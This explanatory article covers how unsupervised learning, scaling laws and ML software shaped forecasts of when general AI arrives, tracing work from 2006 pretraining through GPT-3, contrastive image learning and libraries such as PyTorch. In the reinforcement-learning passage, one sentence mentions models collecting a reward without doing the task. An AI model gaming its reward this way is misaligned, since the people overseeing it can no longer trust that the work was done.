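# How Unsupervised Learning and Better Tools Changed Forecasts of General AI

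## What a forecast of general AI is made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the work people do. Researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive, and around 2020 some of them moved their estimates closer. They reasoned in part that models had begun to learn well from unlabelled data, and that earlier forecasts had ignored how fast research tools improve. How a learning method or a code library affects a forecast depends on what event the forecast is about, how models learn, and what limits them as they grow.

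### The event and its date

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), the machine learning researcher Irpan defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. The term has that meaning below unless a source defines it otherwise. Under the charter of OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, highly autonomous systems need only outperform humans at *most* such work, so a system could satisfy the charter and fail Irpan's test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, scored from 0% to 100% with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people.

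These differences are large enough that whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The journalist George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

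Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, preferred a term defined by consequences. "Transformative AI" is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's more detailed definition would count systems able to do most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of human workers, systems that could replace human scientists in developing a revolutionary technology, and surveillance or weapons powerful enough to cause such a transition themselves. This standard is mostly lower than the one for AGI. For example, a system that only generated hypotheses and designed experiments might meet it.

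"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from surveys of researchers, and its meaning has changed too. Müller and Bostrom's survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. They asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Although the two events sound nearly identical, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116, a gap that Grace and colleagues could not explain. The research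 group Epoch AI similarly cautions in its review of published forecasts that they define the event in different ways and so predict slightly different things.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually written as three years with a probability attached to each. Irpan's timeline of August 2020, for example, was 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. These probabilities are cumulative, so the probability of arrival between 2035 and 2045 is 40%, an average of four percentage points a year. It is also 40% for the following 25 years, an average of 1.6 points a year. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The 50% year is a median, not a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year.

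The form of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years matching fixed probabilities, and the other half for the probabilities matching fixed years. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years ahead, while the second put it 34 years ahead. A forecast revision of five or ten years is small compared with that 17-year gap.

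### How models learn

A machine learning model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs improve. The kinds of learning differ in the source of the standard used to judge improvement.

Supervised learning relies on labels, the correct answers that people attach to training examples. Someone labels ten thousand photographs "cat" or "dog", and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. Unsupervised learning uses no such labels. A program might sort the same photographs into groups by resemblance. In self-supervised learning, a form of unsupervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself. If the last word of "the cat sat on the mat" is hidden, that word is the correct answer. A page of text provides hundreds of these exercises without anyone having to label them.

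Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward instead of correct answers. A chess program tries out moves and gets a point when it wins, without anyone showing it the right move. Irpan doubts that this avoids labelling in practice, because often a person must check that the model isn't collecting the reward without doing the task, or human raters must supply the reward.

Most current systems combine several of these. Pretraining is the first, general stage of training, which uses a very large body of data and is now usually self-supervised. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set for a particular purpose. A company might take a model pretrained on web text and fine-tune it on two thousand customer letters that its staff have sorted by type of complaint. Two thousand can be enough because the model has already learned the language from the web text. Pretraining can also be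 supervised. Around 2015, according to Irpan, the closest thing to a general starting point was a set of image features learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled.

### Model size, data and compute

Researchers measure the amount of computation used in training, called compute, by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to make a prediction and about 4N more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND operations.

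In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the models' error fell along smooth curves as parameters and compute increased. They measured error as loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With plenty of data, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N lowers loss by about 5%. When researchers use compute optimally, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.050, where C is the amount of compute, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. Fitted formulas like these are called scaling laws. They predict loss, but Kaplan and colleagues left open how far a lower loss would translate into better performance on useful tasks.

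A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues give two relations between model size N and dataset size D. To limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training text at the expense of new text, D should grow as N^0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times the data. They warn that this does not usually make the best use of compute. For a fixed compute budget C, they found it better to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. N then grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so D grows only as N^0.37. In 2020 Irpan mistakenly quoted the 0.74 relation as the fixed-budget rule.

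The two relations also eventually contradict each other. If data grow that slowly, large enough models must overfit, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at or before about 10^12 parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues replaced the fixed-budget rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models. In one of their three methods, they tried a range of model sizes at each of nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.49, and the best amount of data D grew as C^0.51. The other two methods gave similar exponents. Because the exponents for N and D are nearly equal, data should grow in proportion to model size.

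The rule follows from the loss formula that they fitted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β at the optimum. The optimal N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that measured values of α and β are close to each other. Both exponents are therefore near one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant, at about 20.

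| Rule | Growth of data D | Data needed for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, to limit overfitting | N^0.74 | 5.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, for a fixed budget | N^0.37 | 2.3 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, for a fixed budget | N | 10 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla, and the rule is now known by that name. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

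Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier rule favoured size so strongly because Kaplan and colleagues had used very small models and a single schedule for shrinking the training adjustments, whatever the length of the run. Later work points more to how parameters and operations were counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) stresses that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. A survey of exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites an experiment that traced the gap between the two rules to three causes other than the schedule: the counting of operations, the warm-up at the start of training and the tuning of the optimizer.

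The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the proportional rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups also found that model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion, but that one of them found that better data lower the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Skaling* (2026) fits a modified loss formula whose best ratio differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100 at the largest compute scales.

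The exponent affects a timeline because it determines how much more data a larger model needs. If people must label every example, a model ten times larger needs about two to ten times as much labelling, whereas if the model learns from unlabelled text, developers only have to collect more of it. Both teams fitted their exponents to unlabelled text, so applying them to labelled data is a guess.

### From compute to years

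In its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI describes a "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for the same capability. Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the compute actually used. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one, 10^24 operations with the new method count as 3 × 10^24 operations of effective compute. Some methods help large models more than small ones, so a single factor only approximates their gain.

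Suppose that AGI needs R times the effective compute of today's best systems. Let training compute grow by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a. After t years effective compute has grown by (c × a)^t, and setting this equal to R gives the wait:

t = ln R / ln(c × a)

Since ln(c × a) equals ln c + ln a, growth in efficiency counts as much as growth in hardware and spending. Leaving efficiency out of a forecast is the same as setting a to 1. If efficiency is growing as fast as compute, this makes the predicted wait twice as long as it should be. A single discovery that improves efficiency by a factor of g, without changing the yearly rates, brings the date forward by ln g / ln(c × a) years.

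R is by far the weakest part, because no experiment measures how much compute AGI would need. Guesses can differ by many factors of ten, and each factor of ten adds ln 10 / ln(c × a) years. A forecaster can turn that uncertainty into a timeline by trying many plausible combinations of R, c and a and calculating what share reach the goal by each year.

The formula also assumes there is enough data to make use of the compute. When labels are scarce, more compute allows a larger model than the labeled data can train well. Unsupervised learning could therefore shorten a timeline even if it saved no compute, by making unlabeled data usable.

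### What counts as a tool

Research tools affect the forecast mainly through a. A tool is anything that lets a researcher do more per hour, though Irpan admits that the word is fuzzy and uses it for three different things. Code libraries are the clearest example. Researchers who once wrote neural networks in Caffe or Theano moved to TensorFlow and PyTorch. A library can also raise c slightly, because well-written code leaves fewer processors idle during training.

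Reusable models and methods are tools for whoever builds on them. For example, computer vision specialists produce networks that recognise objects, and people who work on robots use those networks as components. When the networks improve, the robots improve without any new idea in robotics.

AI assistants, such as programs that write code from a description, are tools in another sense. Writers on AI also call the programs a model can use while it works "tools", such as a calculator or a search engine. These extend what a finished system can do, which is separate from the speed of research.

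Assistants are the biggest problem for the formula, which treats *a* as a constant. If AI systems do part of the research that raises efficiency, *a* depends on how good those systems already are. A forecast that holds *a* fixed will then give too late a date for general AI, unless new ideas become harder to find at least as fast as the assistants improve.

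## 2006 to 2020: learning without labels, from disappointment to GPT-3

Irpan recalls that in 2010 it was common wisdom that a deep neural network should learn from unlabelled data before it was trained on labelled data. Five years later most applications used labelled data alone, but by 2020 unlabelled data had come back into use with GPT-3. Current systems are far ahead of all the models from this period, but those models matter to the forecasts because researchers used them to judge how serious the label problem was.

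### Training one layer at a time

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Most of a network's parameters are these weights. A network with several layers between input and output is called deep, and in the early 2000s deep networks were hard to train. The usual method, backpropagation, traces the error at the output back through the layers to find how each weight should change. When the weights started out random, this method often produced a network that did badly on new examples.

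Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, found better starting weights by training the layers separately:

1. Train the bottom layer alone, without labels, until its outputs hold enough information to rebuild the input image.
2. Freeze its weights, pass every image through it, and treat the outputs as a new dataset.
3. Train the next layer on that dataset in the same way, and so on upwards.
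4. Join the layers and adjust all the weights together, now with the labels.

For the first step they used a pair of layers with connections between them but none within either. The weight between pixel i and unit j changes in proportion to

⟨v_i h_j⟩ on real images − ⟨v_i h_j⟩ on rebuilt images

where v_i is the state of the pixel, h_j is the state of the unit, and the brackets mean an average. If a pixel and a unit are active together more often on real images than on the network's own reconstructions, the connection between them grows stronger.

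Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. After the layer-by-layer stage, in which only the top layer used the labels, the network misclassified 2.49% of the test digits. Fine-tuning reduced the error rate to 1.25%, after about a week of total training. The best comparable network trained by backpropagation had an error rate of 1.5%, and the best rival method 1.4%. In this version of the task, the program was given no information about which pixels are neighbours. Networks designed for images already did better, with an error rate of 0.95%, or 0.4% when they also trained on distorted copies of the digits.

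The paper's argument about information is probably its more lasting part. A label constrains the weights only by the number of bits needed to specify it, and specifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. All 60,000 labels therefore supply about 200,000 bits, for a network with about 1.7 million weights. A model that reproduces the images must match 784 pixel values for every example, so it can learn many more weights before it overfits.

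In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining with up to 400 random starts for each kind of network. On MNIST, pretraining cut the average error from 1.81% to 1.41% with one hidden layer and from 1.77% to 1.37% with two. The error kept falling up to four layers with pretraining, but without it the error rose beyond two layers, and networks with five did not train at all.

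They then tested why pretraining helped. Two results suggest that it works as a regulariser, a restriction that limits overfitting, rather than by helping the network fit its training examples more closely. At equal error on the training set, the pretrained networks did better on the test set, and when the layers were small, pretraining did harm. The gain also didn't come just from giving the weights a better range of sizes. Networks that started from random weights with the same spread as the pretrained ones had errors of 1.94% and 1.69%, much worse than the pretrained results.

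An ordinary regulariser matters less as the amount of data grows, so Erhan and colleagues tested pretraining on a practically endless supply of distorted digits. To their surprise, pretraining still helped after millions of labelled examples. If that had held for other data, pretraining would have stayed useful no matter how many labels people produced.

### How labels displaced pretraining

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand classes, with a network trained on about 1.2 million labelled images. Its five best guesses missed the correct class for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had skipped unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple, although they expected it to help.

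In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit the victory to Fei-Fei Li's effort in collecting the labelled images and to Krizhevsky's efficient use of several graphics processors. Two changes to the networks also helped. Rectified linear units, which output zero if their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise, made deep networks easy to train from random weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced overfitting. Pretraining had earlier provided a workable start and protection against overfitting, but these changes were simpler ways to get the same benefits.

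In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) reported that researchers were finding layer-by-layer pretraining added little or nothing when they had plenty of labels, chose starting weights and units well, and trained for long enough. All three had worked on the 2010 experiments that suggested the opposite.

Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, measured how the benefit of pretraining depends on the proportion of images that are labelled. They used networks with rectified linear units and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 50 unlabelled images for every labelled one, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.09 percentage points, from 44.3%. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the labelled images raised it by 2.67 points, and dropout by 0.59. All three together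 raised it by 15.86 points, much more than the sum of the separate gains. When every image was labelled, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.67 points.

That loss is small, and in another comparison, against an older method, pretraining still gained 0.9 points with every image labelled. But its value clearly depended mostly on having many more unlabelled images than labelled ones, which was not the case in the ImageNet competition. When every image has a label, pretraining has no extra images to learn from.

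Results in other fields were mixed. According to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, pretrained networks slightly beat the best speech recognisers on a standard test in 2009, and Google's voice search on Android phones was using later versions of them by 2012. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in the textbook chapter *Representation Learning*, cite a 2015 study of drug chemistry in which pretraining was slightly harmful on average but helped significantly on many individual tasks. They could not predict which tasks would benefit.

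In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that unsupervised learning had helped revive interest in deep networks but had since been "overshadowed by the successes of purely supervised learning". Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, objected in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that the move from unsupervised to supervised learning was no longer new by 2005. If so, researchers had lost enthusiasm for unlabelled data twice, which was a fair reason to doubt a third revival.

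### The cake and the week of labelling

The case for unsupervised learning was still as strong as ever in principle, since people learn most of what they know without labels. At the NeurIPS conference in 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. His slide gave a reward as a few bits now and then, a label as ten to ten thousand bits, and the prediction of missing data, such as the next frames of a video, as millions of bits per example. He conceded on the slide that the comparison was slightly offensive to people who worked on reinforcement learning. Irpan, who is one of them, wrote in 2024 that the comparison had come "slightly true".

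The weakness of the argument is that information about the input may not be useful for the task. A network trained to reconstruct photographs pixel by pixel must get the texture of the grass right before it benefits from detecting a dog on it. Erhan and colleagues had noted in 2010 that pretraining can help only to the extent that knowing the structure of the inputs helps to predict the labels.

Words were the exception, as pretraining helped with them more than with images. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to how a program represents words before any learning. Each word is just an entry in a list, so "cat" is as far from "kitten" as from "carburettor", while the pixel values of images already carry some information about similarity. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which gives each word a list of a few hundred numbers, called a vector. In one version, the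 program adjusts the vectors so that a word's vector predicts the words that appear near it. "Cat" and "kitten" appear near similar words, so their vectors end up close together. Directions in this space can also carry meaning. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014, reaches a similar result by counting. It first records X_ij, the number of times words i and j occur near each other in a large body of text, and then looks for vectors w and constants b such that

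w_i · w_j + b_i + b_j ≈ ln X_ij

Neither method needs labels, and many language programs of the time used one of them as their first layer. But both methods give each word a single vector, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share one. The programs still had to learn everything above the level of the word from labelled examples.

Irpan, who started in machine learning around 2015, saw word vectors as exceptions. He describes unsupervised learning in those years as obviously the right way to learn, but a complete waste of time for anyone who wanted something to work soon. In March 2017 Richard Socher advised people on Twitter to "just label some data for a week and train a classifier" rather than spend a month on an unsupervised problem. Socher was one of the three people behind GloVe, so he had seen unlabelled data work. His advice was good for a single task of modest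 size, but each new task would need another week of labelling.

### Predicting the next word

The method that changed this is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the", and the model knows only three possible next words. It gives each one a score: 2 for "mat", 1 for "floor" and −1 for "moon". To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, a calculation known as the softmax:

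| Word | Score s | e^s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.705 |
| floor | 1 | 2.72 | 0.259 |
| moon | −1 | 0.37 | 0.035 |

The text continues with "mat", so the loss for this prediction is −ln 0.705, or 0.35. If it had continued with "moon", the loss would have been 3.35, because a confident mistake produces a far larger loss than a mild one.

By calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to a score is the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the correct word. To lower the loss, the score for "mat" should rise in proportion to 0.295, while "floor" should fall in proportion to 0.259 and "moon" in proportion to 0.035. Changing the scores by exactly these amounts gives 2.295, 0.741 and −1.035, which raises the probability of "mat" to 0.80 and lowers the loss to 0.22. A real model cannot set its scores directly, so backpropagation works out which changes to the weights would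 move the scores this way, and training makes a small change in that direction.

The model then does the same at every other position in the text. For a text of T words, x_1 to x_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where p is the probability that the model gave to word t after reading the words before it. This is the loss in the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of three words.

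A model that has picked up some grammar, facts and tone will predict better, even though the formula has no explicit terms for them. Knowing the answer helps it continue "The capital of France is", and knowing that a reviewer is angry helps it continue the last line of the review. How much of this a model would learn was an open question in 2017.

### From the sentiment neuron to GPT-3

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported an early sign that learning without labels could work. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, then fed the units' activity to a simple classifier, which learned from labelled examples to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on a standard set of sentences, compared with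 a previous best of 90.2%, and matched earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples.

Most of that ability was concentrated in a single unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron. Its value alone was enough to sort a different set of film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy. When Radford and colleagues fixed it high or low as the network generated text, the network produced glowing or hostile reviews. The network had learned this without any sentiment labels. But it was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is most of what there is to learn, and its features were much less useful on other kinds of text.

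The model now called GPT-1 (2018) used a wider range of text and a better network. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer, a 2017 design that lets the model draw directly on any earlier word when it predicts the next one. It had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it separately on each of 12 language tasks, such as answering exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it beat the best previous result on nine. Without the pretraining on books, the average score dropped by 14.8 points.

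GPT-1 still needed labels for every task, but Radford and colleagues also tested it without them. To judge the tone of a sentence, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Results on such tests were weak but improved steadily during pretraining.

Later in 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They hid about 15% of the tokens in a passage and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, it scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1.

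BERT was the more useful model at the time, but without fine-tuning it could do little except fill in missing words. Petroni and colleagues (2019) used this ability to test its knowledge, giving it sentences such as "Dante was born in ___." On one large set of facts, its first choice was right about a third of the time.

With GPT-2 (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues dropped fine-tuning and tested what a larger next-word predictor could do without it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. They found these pages through links recommended by users of the forum Reddit, so the data reflected human judgements, though nobody had made them to train a model. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, about level with some systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 example questions. It did poorly on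 many other tasks. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, and its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 20 tokens per parameter, so the same compute could have produced a better model.

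Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in two main ways. In "zero-shot" tests, the prompt contained only a description of the task. In "few-shot" tests, it also contained solved examples, usually between 10 and 100. The model's weights stayed the same in both. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA zero-shot and 85.0 few-shot. On the factual questions where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%, it scored 14.6% zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT's 69.0 but well below the best fine-tuned system's 89.0.

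| Model | Size | Training text | Without task-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron (2017) | 4,096 units | 82 million product reviews | Wrote reviews of a chosen tone |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million parameters | About 7,000 books | Weak results on a few tasks |
| BERT (2018) | 340 million parameters | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Filled in missing words, including some facts |
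| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 million web pages | 55 on CoQA, 4.1% of factual questions |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens, mostly web text | 81.5 on CoQA, 14.6% of factual questions |

Few-shot prompts contain labels, since somebody has to solve the examples. But people can write 32 examples in an hour, compared with Socher's week of labelling, and they do not need a new model for each task.

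GPT-3's results were uneven, which makes it hard to call the model general. When given solved examples, it added two-digit numbers without error but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right. It did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Some test questions had also been on the web pages it was trained on. Brown and colleagues tried to remove them, but a programming error left some in, and the model was too expensive to train again. They compared scores with and without the suspect questions and found little difference on most tests. GPT-3 reduced the need for labels, but, as they pointed out, it was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

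### Learning from images by comparison

Next-word prediction does not transfer easily to pictures. A model can give a probability to each token in a list of 50,000, but no one can list every possible next frame of a video. As late as 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that representing all the plausible continuations of a video was essentially an unsolved problem.

Contrastive learning avoids it, because the network never has to produce a pixel. A program takes a photograph and makes two altered copies, cropping each one differently, changing its colours or blurring it. The network turns each copy into a vector. Training pushes the vectors of two copies of the same photograph together and those of different photographs apart. The loss for one copy is

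ℓ = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the copy and its partner, each s⁻ is the similarity between the copy and a copy of some other photograph, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. If the copy's similarity is 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 and −0.1 to copies of two other photographs, and the temperature is 0.5, the fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43.

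This is the same loss used for next-word prediction, but here the network must pick out the other copy of the same photograph from whatever images the program is comparing. Adding more images makes the task harder, and the methods of 2019 and 2020 differ largely in where they get them.

He, Fan and colleagues at Facebook published Momentum Contrast, or MoCo, in November 2019. It keeps a queue of 65,536 vectors from recent images to serve as wrong answers. These vectors would soon be out of date if the network that made them changed quickly, so MoCo makes them with a second network, whose weights move only a thousandth of the way towards the main network's at each training step.

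SimCLR, published by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google in February 2020, drops the queue and processes thousands of images at once. In a batch of 4,096 photographs, each altered copy is compared with 8,190 wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of alterations matters a great deal. Two crops of one photograph tend to share colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about the objects. Strongly altering the colours prevents this.

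Bootstrap Your Own Latent, or BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues at DeepMind in June 2020, trains without using other photographs as wrong answers. One network sees one version of a photograph and learns to predict the vector that a slowly changing copy of itself gives to another version. In practice the network did not end up giving every image the same vector, even though doing so would have reduced its loss to zero. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton could say only that the slow averaging of the weights was "apparently enough" to prevent this.

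### Accuracy with few labels

The standard test of these methods freezes the network after unsupervised training and puts a simple classifier on top, which learns from *all* the ImageNet labels. A high score shows that the network found useful features without labels, though the complete system has still used more than a million of them. The more direct test of the need for labels gives the system only 10% of them, about 128 images per class, or 1%, about 13 per class, and fine-tunes the whole network. The figures below are the share of test images for which the first guess was right, all with the same standard network, ResNet-50:

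| Method | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised from the start | 76.5% | 56.4% | 25.4% |
| MoCo | 60.6% | not reported | not reported |
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 65.6% | 48.3% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 68.8% | 53.2% |

With all the labels, supervised training was still more accurate in mid-2020, although the gap had shrunk in seven months from 16 points to about two. With 1% of the labels, BYOL more than doubled the accuracy of supervised training. Paine and colleagues had also found in 2014 that pretraining helped most where labels were scarcest, but their gain was about four points, compared with nearly 28 for BYOL.

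A SimCLR network four times as wide matched the supervised ResNet-50 at 76.5%, though with many more parameters. Also in June 2020, Chen and colleagues pretrained a very large network without labels, fine-tuned it on a few labeled images, and used it to label the rest. They then trained a ResNet-50 on those labels. With 10% of the human labels, this ResNet-50 reached 77.5%, higher than the ResNet-50 trained on all of them.

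People still guided the network in other ways. By deciding that it should ignore colour and cropping, they told it something about what makes two pictures alike. A different task, such as judging whether fruit is ripe, would need different alterations. ImageNet's makers had also collected the photographs class by class rather than at random, usually with one main object in view, so a method that discards the labels still benefits from that sorting.

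Kaiming He and colleagues also trained MoCo on about a billion Instagram pictures, nearly a thousand times as many as in ImageNet. The resulting features were only slightly better for tasks such as finding objects in a scene, and the researchers suspected that the method was not making full use of the extra data. In 2020, scaling up training on unlabelled images did not yet improve results as much as scaling up training on unlabelled text did.

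The image results also concern only recognising and locating objects, and a network that learns to do this with a tenth of the labels needs less labelled data but doesn't perform a wider range of tasks. Of these systems, only GPT-3 was surprising for the range of tasks it could do. A year later, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton still thought that scale alone would not fix three faults of deep learning: it needed too many labels or trials, it performed poorly when conditions differed from those in training, and it was weak at problems that take a deliberate series of steps. Models have since become very good at many problems of the last kind, but with the help of further training beyond next-word prediction.

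Irpan had already moved his forecast earlier when people began to experiment with GPT-3. That August, he listed its faults: it could take in only a limited amount of text at once, needed the right prompt, and had no aims of its own. He wrote that unsupervised learning was "100% not" good enough yet, but that it was closer than he had expected.

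## From 2010: better software for building and training models

In 2012 Krizhevsky had to write his own graphics-processor routines for the network that won the ImageNet competition. PyTorch, one of today's standard libraries, loads the same network with one line of code. Over the same years, software began to get more useful work out of each chip, and researchers began to share their trained models.

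### What a machine learning library does

Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. Libraries compute these derivatives by automatic differentiation, a method that Seppo Linnainmaa described in 1970. They break a calculation into simple steps with known derivatives, then multiply those derivatives together.

Take a model with one parameter, w, that predicts u = wx, and let the loss be L = (u − t)², where t is the correct answer. Suppose x = 3, t = 5 and w = 2. The forward pass calculates the loss:

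u = 2 × 3 = 6

L = (6 − 5)² = 1

The backward pass starts from the loss and works back to the parameter:

dL/du = 2(u − t) = 2

du/dw = x = 3

dL/dw = 2 × 3 = 6

The slope is positive, so w is too large. Lowering it by a hundredth of the slope, to 1.94, gives a prediction of 5.82 and a loss of 0.67.

The programmer writes only the forward pass. One backward pass then gives the slopes for all the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the model would also work, but a single training step of GPT-3 would then take 175 billion runs. The backward pass does need extra memory, because the library has to store intermediate results such as u until it uses them.

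Libraries also provide ready-made routines for graphics processors (GPUs). Without them, programmers would have to write their own code to keep a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units supplied with data. In 2014 the chipmaker Nvidia released a set of these routines called cuDNN, and adding it to the Caffe library made a standard image network 36% faster.

| Library | Released | Manual work it removed |
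|---|---|---|
| Theano (University of Montreal) | 2010 | Deriving slopes by hand and writing separate GPU code |
| Caffe (Berkeley) | 2013 | Programming standard image networks, which a text file could now describe |
| TensorFlow (Google) | 2015 | Writing code to divide a calculation among many machines |
| PyTorch (Facebook) | 2017 | Laying out the whole calculation before running any of it |
| JAX (Google) | 2018 | Rewriting a function to handle many examples or many chips at once |

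Some newer tools were worse than earlier ones in some ways. Caffe was fast and easy to use for existing kinds of layer, but anyone who invented a new kind had to write its forward and backward passes by hand, which Theano had already made unnecessary. Theano and the first TensorFlow built a complete plan of the calculation before running it, so errors often appeared far from the line that caused them. PyTorch records each operation as the program runs, and a researcher can stop at any line and look at the numbers.

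It is hard to estimate how many working hours all this saved, but easier to measure how much software affected the speed of the chips.

### How much of a chip does useful work

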